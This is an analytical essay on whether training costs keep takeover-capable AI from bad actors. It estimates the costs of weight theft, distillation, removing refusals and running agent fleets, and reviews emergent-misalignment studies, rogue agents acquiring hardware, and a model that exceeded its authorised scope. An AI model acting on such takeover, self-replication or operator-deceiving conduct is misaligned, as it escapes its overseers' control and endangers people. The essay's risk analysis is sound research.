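| Route | What the actor pays for | What the actor inherits | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training from scratch | Chips, power, data, staff and experiments | Published research and free software | Methods that leading developers keep secret |
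| Downloading open weights | A little fine-tuning to remove the safeguards | Pretraining and post-training | Hardware to run the model, and any ability that only closed models have |
| Stealing weights | An intrusion or a corrupt insider | A frontier model, perhaps an unreleased one | Hardware to run the model, the developer's software, and later versions |
| Imitating a stronger model | Access to that model, and training for one's own | Examples of how the stronger model answers | A base model good enough to learn from them, and hardware to run it |

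Downloading is the cheapest route, but an actor can download only what developers choose to release. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (May 2026) named Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, as the most capable open-weight model on its index of general ability. Kimi scored about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5 had the previous August, and 8 points below OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April. An actor relying on downloads was therefore some months behind, and would get a takeover-capable model only after somebody had built one and published it.

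Someone who downloads a model can remove its refusals and also train it to be more capable. Post-training now adds a good deal of ability, so an actor who starts with a strong base model might push it past a threshold that its developer thought it was safely below. It is uncertain how far this could go. Leading developers do their own post-training with far more computing power and staff, so an outsider is unlikely to do it better, but he only has to improve on the released version.

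A thief can get a better model than any with open weights. He might even find a version with no refusals to remove, like the early GPT-4. The file can be small enough to fit on a portable drive. Kimi K2.6, for example, has a trillion weights, which take up 500 gigabytes at half a byte each. The thief would not automatically get the software that spreads the model efficiently across thousands of chips or the tools that let it operate a computer. Not having them would delay an amateur more than a government.

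In imitation, which researchers call distillation, the weights never leave the developer. The imitator asks the stronger model many questions and trains his own model on the answers. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax collected over 13 million exchanges with the Claude model this way. This need not be expensive. In its article on the compute crunch, Epoch AI estimates that heavy use of one version of Claude costs about $300 per 5 million output tokens, including the input. At that rate, 13 million answers of 1,000 tokens each would cost about $800,000.

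The imitator still needs a model that can learn from the copied answers. MiniMax had one because it had spent $141 million in a year on computing for research and development. Copying also captures only the stronger model's answers to questions somebody asked, and a smaller model trained on them may not cope as well with a problem they didn't cover. Imitation therefore makes it cheaper to approach the frontier, but the imitator must still pretrain a model unless it starts from open weights.

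### The hardware to run it

Many people could afford to run one copy of a large model. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold Kimi K2.6 with a little room left for the text it is working on. At $2 an hour per chip, renting the server would cost about $140,000 a year.

No one has established how many copies of a model a takeover would need. For comparison, the largest AI workforce for which a company has published a number is Anthropic's. CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reported in September 2026 that about 30,000 AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by taking a series of actions) were doing research and engineering at any one time on the company's main internal platform. These agents work under human supervision and have not produced a takeover, so the number is only a convenient unit of comparison.

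We can estimate the hardware an actor would need from Epoch AI's article on the compute crunch, which calculates how fast the 3.4 million Nvidia Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 could run Kimi K2.6. If each request contains 25,000 tokens, which is typical for AI programming agents, the chips could together produce 6 billion tokens a second. With 128,000 tokens per request, they could produce only 500 million, because the chip has to read its stored record of the earlier text for every new token.

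Suppose each of the 30,000 agents writes continuously at 35 tokens a second, which Epoch AI treats as the slowest speed users find acceptable. Together they would write about a million tokens a second, which would take about 600 Blackwell chips with the shorter requests and about 7,000 with the longer ones. If each chip rents for $4 an hour and uses 2 kilowatts, including cooling, the chips would cost between $20 million and $250 million a year and draw between 1 and 14 megawatts.

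A different method gives a similar answer. In October 2025, Epoch AI compared the amount of text that OpenAI's models produce in a day with either the amount a person reads, thinks and writes in a day or the amount a model needs to do a day's human work. It estimated that computing power equal to 480,000 H100s could run about 7 million "digital workers" on tasks that the models can do. That is about 15 workers per chip, so 30,000 workers would need about 2,000 chips. The estimate is extremely uncertain. Epoch AI's range ran from 400,000 workers, at which 30,000 would need 36,000 chips, to 300 million, at which they would need 50.

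Either way, running the agents takes far less hardware than training the model. Even 14 megawatts is little more than 1 per cent of the largest data centre's capacity and less than a tenth of what the example training run needs. An installation that size would be hard to pick out among ordinary data centres. The low hardware requirement also helps the developer, because anyone with enough chips to train a model can run a great many copies as soon as training ends.

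The estimate may be too low. Epoch AI guesses that Kimi K2.6 is significantly smaller than GPT-5.5. If a takeover-capable model needed ten times as much compute per token, running 30,000 agents could require up to 70,000 chips and cost up to $2.5 billion a year. The estimate also assumes competent engineers. Before Epoch AI adjusted its calculation to fit real tests, it overestimated the speeds measured in those tests by a factor of five on average, and a thief without the original developer's expertise could get even lower speeds.

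Scarce hardware can also make the model less capable. Bengio and colleagues describe inference-time scaling, in which a model uses more computing to work through intermediate steps before it answers. This has brought especially large gains on difficult problems in mathematics, programming and science. Someone who runs a stolen model with little computing power may therefore get worse plans from it than the developer would, even with the same weights.

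A takeover might require far more than 30,000 agents working at ordinary speed. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario published in 2025, projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company could run about a million copies of a superhuman AI on 6 per cent of its computing power. Each copy would think at 50 times human speed, or 500 words a second. Together they would produce 500 million words a second, several hundred times the output of the 30,000 agents. All the Blackwell chips in the world at the end of 2025 could not have produced that much text from Kimi K2.6 if the requests were long. The forecast relies on large gains in efficiency, so the copies would need less hardware than this comparison implies, but an intruder with a few thousand chips could still run far fewer of them than the model's rightful owner.

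The strongest evidence that running costs would not be a barrier comes from METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI models. METR (2024) examined whether "rogue" AI agents, which no human controls, could multiply by acquiring more hardware. It had expected them to struggle to earn enough money, but came to believe that even fairly weak agents would have many sources of income. It found no "decisive barriers" to their growing to the equivalent of thousands or millions of people. If that is right, an actor would only need to pay for enough hardware to get started.

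METR based this conclusion on analysis of a hypothetical threat, not on observation of agents. An agent population would also take time to grow, and renting or stealing chips on a large scale would give suppliers and victims a chance to notice. Still, the resource argument assumes that an operator must assemble the hardware before the attempt begins, and a model capable of taking over the world may well be able to earn the money for some chips or steal them.

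### When somebody else has paid for the training

The costs above are a high barrier for an actor who must pretrain a model, but they largely fail to stop one who gets the weights from someone else. Pretraining takes at least hundreds of millions of dollars, a large computing installation for months, and enough skilled people to avoid wasting it. An actor who already has the weights can remove the safeguards for very little money and needs perhaps tens of millions of dollars a year to run tens of thousands of agents.

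So the expense of pretraining protects the world only while everyone who has paid for a takeover-capable model keeps it private. Even a careful developer could align its model, publish a sound safety report, and then lose the weights to someone who removes its safeguards. This is the best objection to the resource argument, because premise 3 becomes more likely with each additional holder of such a model, and open release could give the weights to thousands of people.

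Defenders of the resource argument have two answers. The first is that a thief or downloader still needs hardware. This does reduce the number of dangerous actors again, because most of the thousands who downloaded the file could run only a copy or two. It is less of an obstacle to thieves, since the governments most capable of stealing a closely guarded model are also likely to have data centres, or companies that will lend them. The hardware requirement therefore mostly stops actors who would not have managed to steal the weights anyway.

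The thief also falls behind, because stolen weights don't improve by themselves and the developer meanwhile trains a successor. If training compute grows fivefold a year, the developer's model after next could be trained with 25 times as much. To keep up, the thief would have to steal again or pay for his own pretraining.

An actor who stole an advanced model could use it to help develop a more capable one. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development, meaning that it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. But the actor would still need chips for experiments, and the final training run would be no cheaper, so a thief with little hardware would find it hard to keep up with leading developers.

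A stolen model's falling behind also protects people only if taking over becomes harder as everyone else gets stronger models. A model that is a year out of date may have little chance against defenders who have used newer ones to secure their computers and watch for attacks. If defenders have not improved their security, the old model is as dangerous as it was when it was stolen.

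## How long would the cost of training keep such models out of reach?

Most people cannot afford to pretrain a frontier model today, but the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls every year. Someone who cannot afford to train a takeover-capable model when the first one appears may be able to train an equally capable one a few years later. Cost therefore delays access, and the length of the delay depends on how fast the cost falls and whether anyone publishes, leaks or steals the weights in the meantime.

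### Why the same ability gets cheaper

Training an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures by what they show, to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of almost fourfold a year. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives this example and that of GPT-3, which took at least $4.6 million of computing to train in 2020. Two years later, a company called Mosaic claimed to have matched GPT-3 for a tenth of the price, which would be a fall of a little over threefold a year.

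Cheaper hardware explains part of this. Pilz and colleagues cite a finding that the computing power a dollar buys in AI chips doubles about every two years. At that rate, cheaper hardware alone would take about 13 years to cut the price a hundredfold.

The rest comes from needing less computing, which researchers call algorithmic progress. The name may be misleading, because Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues that most of the gain might come from better training data. Developers now select their data carefully and use other models to generate some of it. Distillation, which trains a model to imitate a larger one, can also save a great deal of computing. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the ability of the model it imitated, and training it took 3 per cent of the computing. Because somebody must train the larger model first, distillation helps those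 who follow the frontier, as bad actors with small budgets will, more than those who push it forward.

### How fast the price falls

Published estimates of algorithmic progress run from about threefold to about sixtyfold a year, partly because they measure different things.

The lowest estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected more than 200 evaluations, from 2012 to 2023, of how well language models predict the next word in standard collections of text. They then fitted an equation in which a model's error falls as the model and its training data grow, and each passing year has the same effect as some extra size and data. They estimated that the computing needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every 8 months (95 per cent confidence interval roughly 5 to 14 months), which is a little under threefold a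 year. The estimate covers gains from pretraining but not post-training.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single score for each model. They assumed that the score depends on computing in this way:

*score = k × ln(F) + b*

Here *F* is the number of operations used in training, *k* is how much the score rises with more computing, and *b* is the quality of the methods and data. To find *k*, they used three families of Llama models. Within each family, Meta trained models of different sizes by the same recipe, so differences in score reflect computing alone. The average *k* was 0.168. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the computing needed for a given score fell by a factor of

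e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

each year. Only twelve models determine *k*, and the three families disagree. Allowing for that, the researchers give a range of 1 to 50. At 1 the price never falls, and at 50 it falls faster than in almost any other industry.

The highest estimate appears in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a 2025 analysis by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that works on the dangers of advanced AI. Scher took a series of scores on an index of ten tests and measured how quickly the smallest amount of training computing used to reach each one fell between 2023 and 2025. The median across the scores was 16-fold a year, and an average that gave more weight to the scores with better data was about 60-fold. For example, the Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B. The newer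 model did better on the tests, although its training took about a tenth of the computing, which would be a pace of about 40-fold a year.

Scher's figures measure catch-up, meaning how much less computing a follower needs than the first developer to reach the same capability. He counts distilled models, which Ho and Denain's team tried to exclude because they wanted to know how fast leading developers' methods improve. Catch-up is more relevant here because a bad actor can learn from other people's models and doesn't care whether his methods are original.

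But it probably overstates the fall in cost. Developers increasingly train models to do well on the tests themselves. Recent models also use more computing for each answer, so higher running costs offset some of what a follower saves in training. The results are also unstable, with rates for individual scores ranging from twofold to 30,000-fold a year. A critic who replied to the post suspected that two wastefully trained models, Grok 3 and a large Llama, accounted for the result. Scher left them out and got 16 and 44 instead of 16 and 60. The critic conceded the point and still thought the method gave too high a rate, but agreed that threefold was too low for catch-up.

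Scher himself expects about 20-fold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true rate is between 2 and 200. Epoch AI's best guess is 10-fold, with an 80 per cent range of 2 to 50, but it warns that the evidence is poor.

The rate may also depend on how much computing an actor has. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared modern methods with those of about a decade earlier and found that the improvement was much greater in large training runs. For a run of 10^16 operations, ten years of progress might have reduced the computing needed by a factor of only 20, less than the factor of 32 that the researchers expect from better hardware over the same period. A hobbyist may therefore gain much less from new methods than a company does. But $10 million buys roughly 7 × 10^24 operations at the prices used earlier for Grok 4, so someone with that budget would not be training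 at a small scale. The experiments used at most 10^18 operations, and nobody has run the same comparison at the scale of a frontier model.

### From a rate to a date

Suppose the first takeover-capable model costs *C* to train, an actor can spend *B*, and the cost of training an equally capable model falls by a factor of *g* each year. After *t* years the cost is *C* ÷ *g*^*t*. Setting this equal to *B* gives the delay:

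*t* = ln(*C* ÷ *B*) ÷ ln(*g*)

If a model costs $1 billion to train and an actor has $10 million, *C* ÷ *B* is 100. The estimates above measure computing, not dollars, so the last column of the table adds the effect of hardware prices halving every two years.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in computing needed | Delay in years | Delay if hardware also gets cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3-fold | 4.2 | 3.2 |
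| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6-fold | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10-fold | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| MIRI, median | 16-fold | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60-fold | 1.1 | 1.0 |

Because the formula uses logarithms, even large errors in cost change the estimated delay only moderately. If the first model cost $10 billion instead of $1 billion, the delay would grow by half, from 4.2 years to 6.3 at the slowest rate and from 1.1 to 1.7 at the fastest. For a $1 billion model, an actor with $100 million would wait half as long as one with $10 million.

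The wait begins when the first takeover-capable model exists, which may be years away, and *C* is the cost of training that model at that time. The formula also assumes that everyone can use the latest methods. Pilz and colleagues point out that leading developers increasingly keep theirs secret, so improvements reach outsiders through leaks, through staff who change jobs, or when someone else has the same idea. An actor who lacked those methods, or who had to spend part of his $10 million on failed experiments, would wait longer.

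*g* may also change over time. Bengio and colleagues think AI progress could plausibly slow, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically by 2030. The gains could slow if they depend on scale and training runs stop growing, or speed up if AI systems do AI research. Given this uncertainty, one to four years is a reasonable working range for this actor, but an answer outside it would not be surprising.

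### How far open-weight models trail

The formula applies to someone who has to train the model himself. If a rich developer trains an equally capable model and publishes the weights, the delay ends with the first such release, whatever the value of *B*.

Recent open-weight models have followed the frontier closely. Epoch AI reported in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best models of any kind by an average of 3 months on its index of general ability. In May 2026, it put the average lag since January at 4 months. The gap looks wider on some skills. The UK AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind on cyber tasks. *Open-weight models*, a collection of Epoch AI's findings, puts the lag in cyber abilities at 6 to 7 months as of October 2026, with Z.ai's GLM-5.3 the best open-weight model on that measure. On a test of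 reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly, the lag was about 7 months.

The true gap may be larger than general tests suggest. *How far behind are open models?*, which compared public tests with tests whose questions are secret, found that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applied to Epoch AI's index, four months would become nearly eight. Developers can prepare a model for a public test, deliberately or not, but not for questions they have never seen. Tests may also overstate the gap, because testers often rent open-weight models from companies that may run them badly.

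A lag measured this way is also the time open developers took to reach a level that closed models had already passed, so it doesn't show how long they will take to reach today's best closed model. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, and the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek R1 matched it 4.3 months later, according to *How far behind are open models?*. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) makes the same distinction between matching an earlier model and matching the current best. In June 2026 the open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 51 on an index of ability, level with a GPT model from 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model had already reached 60.

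Even eight months is shorter than every delay in the table, and four months is about a third of the shortest. This is because several open-weight developers have large budgets and skilled staff, and can also distil stronger models. If the computing needed falls tenfold each year, a developer who waits four months needs about half of what the leader used. The developer then gives the model to people who could not have paid for a thousandth of its cost.

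These people still need to run the model, but that gets cheaper too. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year. Scher cites research finding that the price of running models at a given level of performance fell 5- to 10-fold a year. The 30,000 agents in the earlier calculation would cost $20–250 million a year to run. After one year of such price declines, they would cost $2–50 million a year.

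We can use the lag to estimate when an equally capable open-weight model could appear. Its developer might still decide it is too dangerous to publish, but past lags are a guide to what will happen if developers keep publishing models as they have.

### A fixed line or a moving target

The delay ends when a bad actor has a capable enough model, but the capability he needs may change while he waits. Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of cheaper training, adapted from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020). The access effect is that more people can afford a given level of capability. The performance effect is that every budget, including the largest, buys more capability than before. Followers therefore keep reaching levels that the leaders reached earlier, while the leaders advance further.

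The figures from Ho and Denain's team show how far apart the two groups could drift. On their scale GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The best models improve by about 0.55 a year, while someone who never increases his training computing gains about 0.3 a year from better methods. An actor with a hundredth of the leaders' computing starts 0.77 behind and needs about 2.6 years to reach their original level. By then the leaders are 1.4 ahead of him, which is more than the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5. He has crossed the line they crossed and fallen further behind them at the same time. (The 0.3 is uncertain and could be anything from 0.1 to 0.5.)

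If a fixed level of ability is enough to cause a catastrophe, the cost of training will eventually stop being a barrier, and only the timing is uncertain. But if a system has to beat the best defenders of its day, our actor may never be able to train one, in which case premise 2 would be false for him however cheap training becomes.

Evidence from biology supports the view that a fixed level of ability is enough to do serious harm. A pathogen does not become less deadly because somebody else has a better model, and Pilz and colleagues doubt that even a much stronger protein-design system could easily find a cure for everything a weaker one can design. A lead also stops mattering where ability reaches a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s, so a better one now can be only slightly more accurate. If persuading or blackmailing a key official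 has a similar ceiling, a model that is years out of date could do it as well as the newest.

An old model can also be dangerous if defenders are slow. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes, but users had not yet received the updates. GLM-5.3 was half a year behind the best closed models, yet that lag did not protect people with outdated browsers.

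The other view is stronger for direct contests, such as financial trading and court cases, where Pilz and colleagues note that a small advantage over an opponent can decide the result. Holding on to power would probably be a contest too. A system that tried to take over would face armies, governments and companies with better models and far more chips, and it would have to keep winning after they noticed the attempt.

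The ability needed for a takeover seems more likely to rise over time than the ability needed to start a pandemic, though an operator might start a pandemic to bring about a takeover. Defences will most likely improve, but more slowly than the best models. Suppose they raise the ability needed for a takeover by 0.15 a year on Ho and Denain's scale. Our actor would then close the gap by 0.15 a year instead of 0.3, so his delay would double from 2.6 years to a little over five. If defences raised the required ability by 0.3 a year or more, he would never catch up.

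Open release weakens this protection. Someone who always downloads the best available model improves as fast as the frontier, about 0.55 a year, and stays four months behind it. If defences gain 0.15 a year, they would reach the necessary level after about five and a half months, compared with four if defences did not improve. To keep them out for good, defences would have to improve as fast as the best models, and the defenders would need to stay secure against a system only four months older than their own.

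### What a delay is worth

A delay only postpones the harm unless people use it to prepare. Pilz and colleagues argue that the time between the discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to malicious or irresponsible actors is critical for protecting society, and that large developers should use it to test their models and share what they find with governments. Defenders might not manage to turn that time into protection, but they cannot respond to a danger before they know about it. The delay starts when the model exists, so if open-weight models trail by four months and a developer takes three to discover what its model can do, defenders have one month left to prepare. Pilz and colleagues also warn that some dangerous abilities may come to light only after a model is widely available.

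The real lag is somewhat longer than the measured one, because Epoch AI dates a closed model from its public release, and the developer has usually had it for some time before then. A company can use those extra weeks or months if it tests the model thoroughly before release and warns the people who would have to respond.

The length of the delay also affects what defenders can finish. Four months is long enough to repair many software flaws, but not to build vaccine factories or negotiate a treaty. Four years might be enough for both. For the actor with $10 million, keeping the weights of every takeover-capable model private would lengthen the delay from a few months to between one and four years. A tenfold increase in the cost of training would add less time than that.

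## Would those able to build such models leave alignment out?

Premise 3 is that at least one actor with a takeover-capable model will remove or omit the safeguards. The calculation behind it uses a single probability *p* for each actor, so it doesn't distinguish between kinds of safeguard. Someone who wants to remove a model's refusals may still badly want it to follow his orders.

### What a bad actor would keep

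Some safeguards restrain the operator, such as refusals to help with a weapon and monitoring that lets someone else see what he is doing. But whatever his aims, he also wants the model to work reliably, report honestly to him what it has done, and stay within his instructions. A criminal may need these safety properties more than an honest company does, since he can't go to court when his system ruins a plan.

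Developers often train behaviours that serve a model's owner together with behaviours that restrain him, and the difference between the two can be small. A model that won't seize power for itself serves its owner, but it also restrains him if it won't help him seize power.

A calculating bad actor has reason to remove a model's restraints but keep the properties that serve him, while a careless developer may end up with neither. We therefore need two estimates of *p*, one for missing restraints and one for missing the properties that serve the actor. Suppose ten actors decide independently, and each has a 20 per cent chance of running a model without restraints but only a 2 per cent chance of neglecting the properties that serve him. The chance that at least one drops the restraints is 89 per cent, and the chance that at least one neglects the other properties is 18 per cent. These figures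 are invented, but they show how premise 3 could be nearly certain when the danger is a person ordering an obedient system to seize power, and much less certain when the danger is a system escaping everyone's control.

An operator's self-interest only protects the qualities he can check. He will soon notice an agent that deletes his files, but he may not notice one that fakes its results, and he may be unable to tell a loyal agent from one that is waiting for a chance to act against him. He may also lack the skill to make a trustworthy model, however much he wants one. If aligning a takeover-capable model turns out to be very hard, a highly motivated terrorist could end up with a model as misaligned as if he had never tried.

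An actor who downloads or steals a model gets whatever reliability the original developer achieved, while one who trains a model from scratch has to reproduce it.

### Hubinger's case for uniform alignment

In 2020, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger argued that advanced AI systems will probably all be about equally aligned or misaligned. He reasoned that training the first such system will take far more computing than running it, so its developer can run many copies and has little reason to train a new system for each use. Most other organisations will find it much cheaper to buy or license a copy than to train a rival. Some will compete anyway, such as a government that doesn't want to depend on another country's AI. But he argued that these competitors will copy the method that has already worked, because a failed training run costs so much.

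Hubinger expects the similarity to last. Developers will use the first system to help build its successors, and if it is good at alignment work, they should be about as well aligned as it is. Developers who fine-tune the old system or reuse the old techniques should also get similar results. He grants that training will eventually become cheap enough for people who take more risks, but by then he expects the best systems to be so far ahead that the latecomers' models probably pose no existential threat. This last claim fails if a fixed level of ability is enough for a takeover, or if someone publishes the weights of a leading model.

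If Hubinger is right, the formula behind premise 3 is badly wrong for careless developers, because it treats their failures as independent. Suppose ten developers each have a 10 per cent chance of building a misaligned system. If the chances are independent, the chance that at least one developer fails is 65 per cent. If all ten use the same method, and it works either for everyone or for no one, the chance is only 10 per cent. But if the method fails, all ten systems are misaligned, and no aligned ones are left to resist.

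Hubinger concludes that aligning the first advanced system properly is critical because later ones will probably resemble it. Developers who copy one careful developer's work could then end up with aligned systems too, which is nearly the opposite of the futility argument.

### Same recipe, different models

Commenters disputed several steps of Hubinger's argument. One agreed that developers would use similar algorithms but denied that this would make their systems similarly aligned. Alignment depends heavily on fine-tuning, the commenter argued, and developers will fine-tune for very different tasks. The commenter still expected alignment to be fairly uniform in the end, but only because people would work to achieve it.

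Hubinger replied that fine-tuning matters only until a system is general enough to do every task its developer needs. After that, fine-tuning it for one task mainly selects which of its abilities it uses, and he doesn't expect that to change whether the system is really trying to do what its operator wants.

Another commenter asked whether there was any argument that nobody could fine-tune an aligned system into a misaligned one, and leaned toward thinking that fine-tuning can produce more or less a different model. The commenter also thought that once training from scratch had visibly worked, somebody would do it again at any price. A further objection was that a second developer might skimp on alignment if it had cost the first one money without improving everyday performance. Hubinger answered that anyone building such a system would care about alignment, and that copying a known method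 would be the easiest and least risky way to achieve it.

Some historical evidence supports him. As one commenter pointed out, nearly all the fighting aircraft of the First World War were biplanes, and those of the Second were monoplanes with metal skins, whichever country built them. Rivals who compete directly tend to adopt the same designs. But in the Manhattan Project, American scientists developed two different bombs at once because they didn't know which would work. Similar designs also aren't necessarily safe. If two armies both dismiss the danger of misalignment, they may build similar AI generals that both turn on their owners.

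Hubinger's economic argument is strongest for properties that every buyer wants. It doesn't work for restraints, because a buyer who dislikes them has a reason to remove them, and the experiments on refusals show that anyone with the weights can do so cheaply. Even if the original developers' models were all alike, refusals would therefore not be secure once the weights were released or stolen. It is less clear whether properties that serve the operator would survive such tampering.

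### How a narrow lesson spreads

Fine-tuning can damage far more of a model's behaviour than the person doing it intends. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models to write code with security flaws, then asked them about subjects unrelated to programming. Nature Asia's Japanese summary of the paper (2026) gives the results for OpenAI's GPT-4o. The original model rarely wrote insecure code, while the fine-tuned version did so more than 80 per cent of the time. On a selected set of unrelated questions, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 0 per cent for the original. Its answers to requests for philosophical reflections included the claim that AI should enslave humanity, and it sometimes offered harmful or violent advice.

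The researchers call this emergent misalignment. They also found it in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a model from Alibaba, so it isn't unique to OpenAI's training. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* reports that experts in a pre-registered survey failed to predict it.

The 20 per cent comes from questions the researchers selected, so it is not a general rate of bad behaviour. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) warns that reported rates depend strongly on which questions a team uses. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, likewise describe the misalignment as broad but uneven. The unevenness is not just chance, because a model's internal activity on a question before the narrow fine-tuning helped them predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards.

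Researchers disagree about why training a model to write bad code makes it behave badly in so many other areas. One explanation is that training produces a generally bad model more easily than one that is bad only at one task. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* found that models can learn the narrow task alone, but that the general solution is measurably more stable and efficient. Zhang and colleagues tried different training schedules to get a model that learned its narrow task equally well but stayed better aligned elsewhere, and found no strong examples.

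Another explanation is that the model already contains a sort of villainous character, learned in pretraining, and that fine-tuning brings it out. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* tests this idea. The researchers found a pattern in the model's activations that was common to harmful training data from four unrelated fields and was present before any fine-tuning. Blocking the pattern throughout fine-tuning cut the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7 per cent to zero. Adding it to a model that had not had the harmful training raised misalignment to as much as 45.4 per cent, with larger additions producing more. This is good evidence that the pattern helps cause the behaviour in the models they studied.

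### Can the owner of a stripped model trust it?

If tampering made models broadly misaligned, a bad actor would have to either keep a model's refusals or risk being deceived by it himself. That would discourage calculating operators, but it would make careless ones more dangerous, since they might run such a model without knowing they had made it misaligned.

The evidence for this is weaker than it first appears, because removing refusals is not the same as teaching a model to sabotage its user. In the main experiment, the model learned to give flawed code to people who had not asked for flaws. A referee notes in the *Peer Review File* for Betley's paper that the broad misalignment doesn't appear when the user in the training examples deliberately asks for insecure code. It also largely disappeared in an earlier version of the experiment that presented nearly the same code as material for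 a security course. The effect seems to depend on the intention that the examples imply.

An operator who wants to strip refusals would naturally train the model on examples in which people openly ask for harmful things and get them. The model is helping its user in those examples, so they are more like the harmless control than the insecure code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) treats weakened refusal and emergent misalignment as related but distinct failures, and introduces a test for telling such failures apart. A competent operator may therefore be able to remove a model's refusals while keeping it loyal.

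A less competent bad actor might collect whatever harmful text he can find, and some of it would probably show an assistant deceiving or injuring its user. Mixing sources would not necessarily reduce the problem. When the researchers who studied the persona pattern spread a fixed amount of bad data over more subjects, broad misalignment increased. The type of data also affects how the model misbehaves. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites earlier work in which models trained on insecure code tended to seek control and violate privacy, while models trained on incorrect advice made directly harmful recommendations.

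The owner might not spot the damage, because a model that misbehaves on only some subjects can pass a casual test. Repairing it could also be difficult, because editing the weights after the harmful training did not remove the bad disposition. But he probably still has the original model, so he can start again with better data or use a method such as blocking the harmful pattern during training. Research that explains how to prevent emergent misalignment would help him as much as it helps an honest company.

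No one has shown that these models would act against an owner in the middle of a long plan, either. Most of the evidence consists of answers to questions, and a model whose answers praise the enslavement of humanity may still do its assigned work. But the owner has less reason to trust the altered model, because the original developer's tests no longer apply to it and he would need to repeat them.

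Even expert developers struggle to change one behaviour without disturbing others. Rohin Shah, who heads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, told Robert Wiblin that a single set of weights has to satisfy perhaps a hundred requirements, and that a change meant to improve one, such as safety, has unforeseen effects on the rest. Someone who removes a safeguard should also expect side effects, and is unlikely to have Google's means of finding them.

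### Alignment as a condition of winning

Developers who are not trying to do harm may have a stronger reason to align their models, which is that they want to sell them. In *Want to win the AGI race?*, Leopold Aschenbrenner (2023) argues that even someone who cares only about winning the race to AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches or exceeds humans at most tasks) should invest much more in alignment. He thinks a company could well be unable to deploy such a system because it can't show that the system is safe.

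He expects governments, journalists, employees and company boards to react strongly as AI becomes more powerful, much as governments imposed lockdowns within weeks of seeming to ignore covid. The reaction may be clumsy, but he doubts that anyone could deploy a system that many experts gave a 10 per cent chance of destroying humanity. A company also can't put a model to work across the economy if it can't stop the model from breaking the law. Present methods rely on people to judge a model's behaviour, and he argues that these methods will fail once a model writes, say, 100,000 lines of code that no person can follow.

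Aschenbrenner says a solution to alignment would be extremely valuable commercially even if poor alignment turned out to be a big barrier to deployment in only half of the possible futures. One reader of his essay concluded that safety work would then complement work on making models more capable, because a developer would need both to have a product.

According to the Reuters article *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, in September 2026 OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. A model that exceeds its scope fails to serve its operator, and customers who let an AI agent into their computers have reason to care about that.

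The case supports Aschenbrenner, but only for a company that sells to the public and has a reputation to lose. A government that builds a model in secret doesn't have to satisfy such customers, and someone who steals a model doesn't answer to a board. A company can also keep using a model internally after deciding it is unfit for sale, because shelving a release doesn't destroy the weights. People outside the company may never learn how the model behaves there.

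Commercial value could also slow the spread of good methods. Aschenbrenner suggests that companies might keep alignment techniques secret if those techniques give them an advantage. Careless developers would then be unable to learn methods they had reason to adopt, which would weaken Hubinger's expectation that latecomers will copy whatever worked.

### What competition erodes

Anthropic's conduct in the same year suggests the opposite. In its earlier safety policy, Anthropic pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that, under the revised policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

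The argument for the change is reasonable. If a rival is just behind, a careful developer that stops may hand the lead to someone who takes fewer precautions. But the exception applies when the race is close, which is also when developers are under the most pressure to skip precautions. If every company adopted the same rule and none had a significant lead, none would have to pause, even if all of them thought the danger was serious.

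The two decisions are compatible. OpenAI had found a defect in a particular product, and much of the harm from releasing it would have fallen on OpenAI. A pledge to pause guards against dangers that may not yet have appeared in any test, and the company that pauses bears all the losses while everyone shares the benefit.

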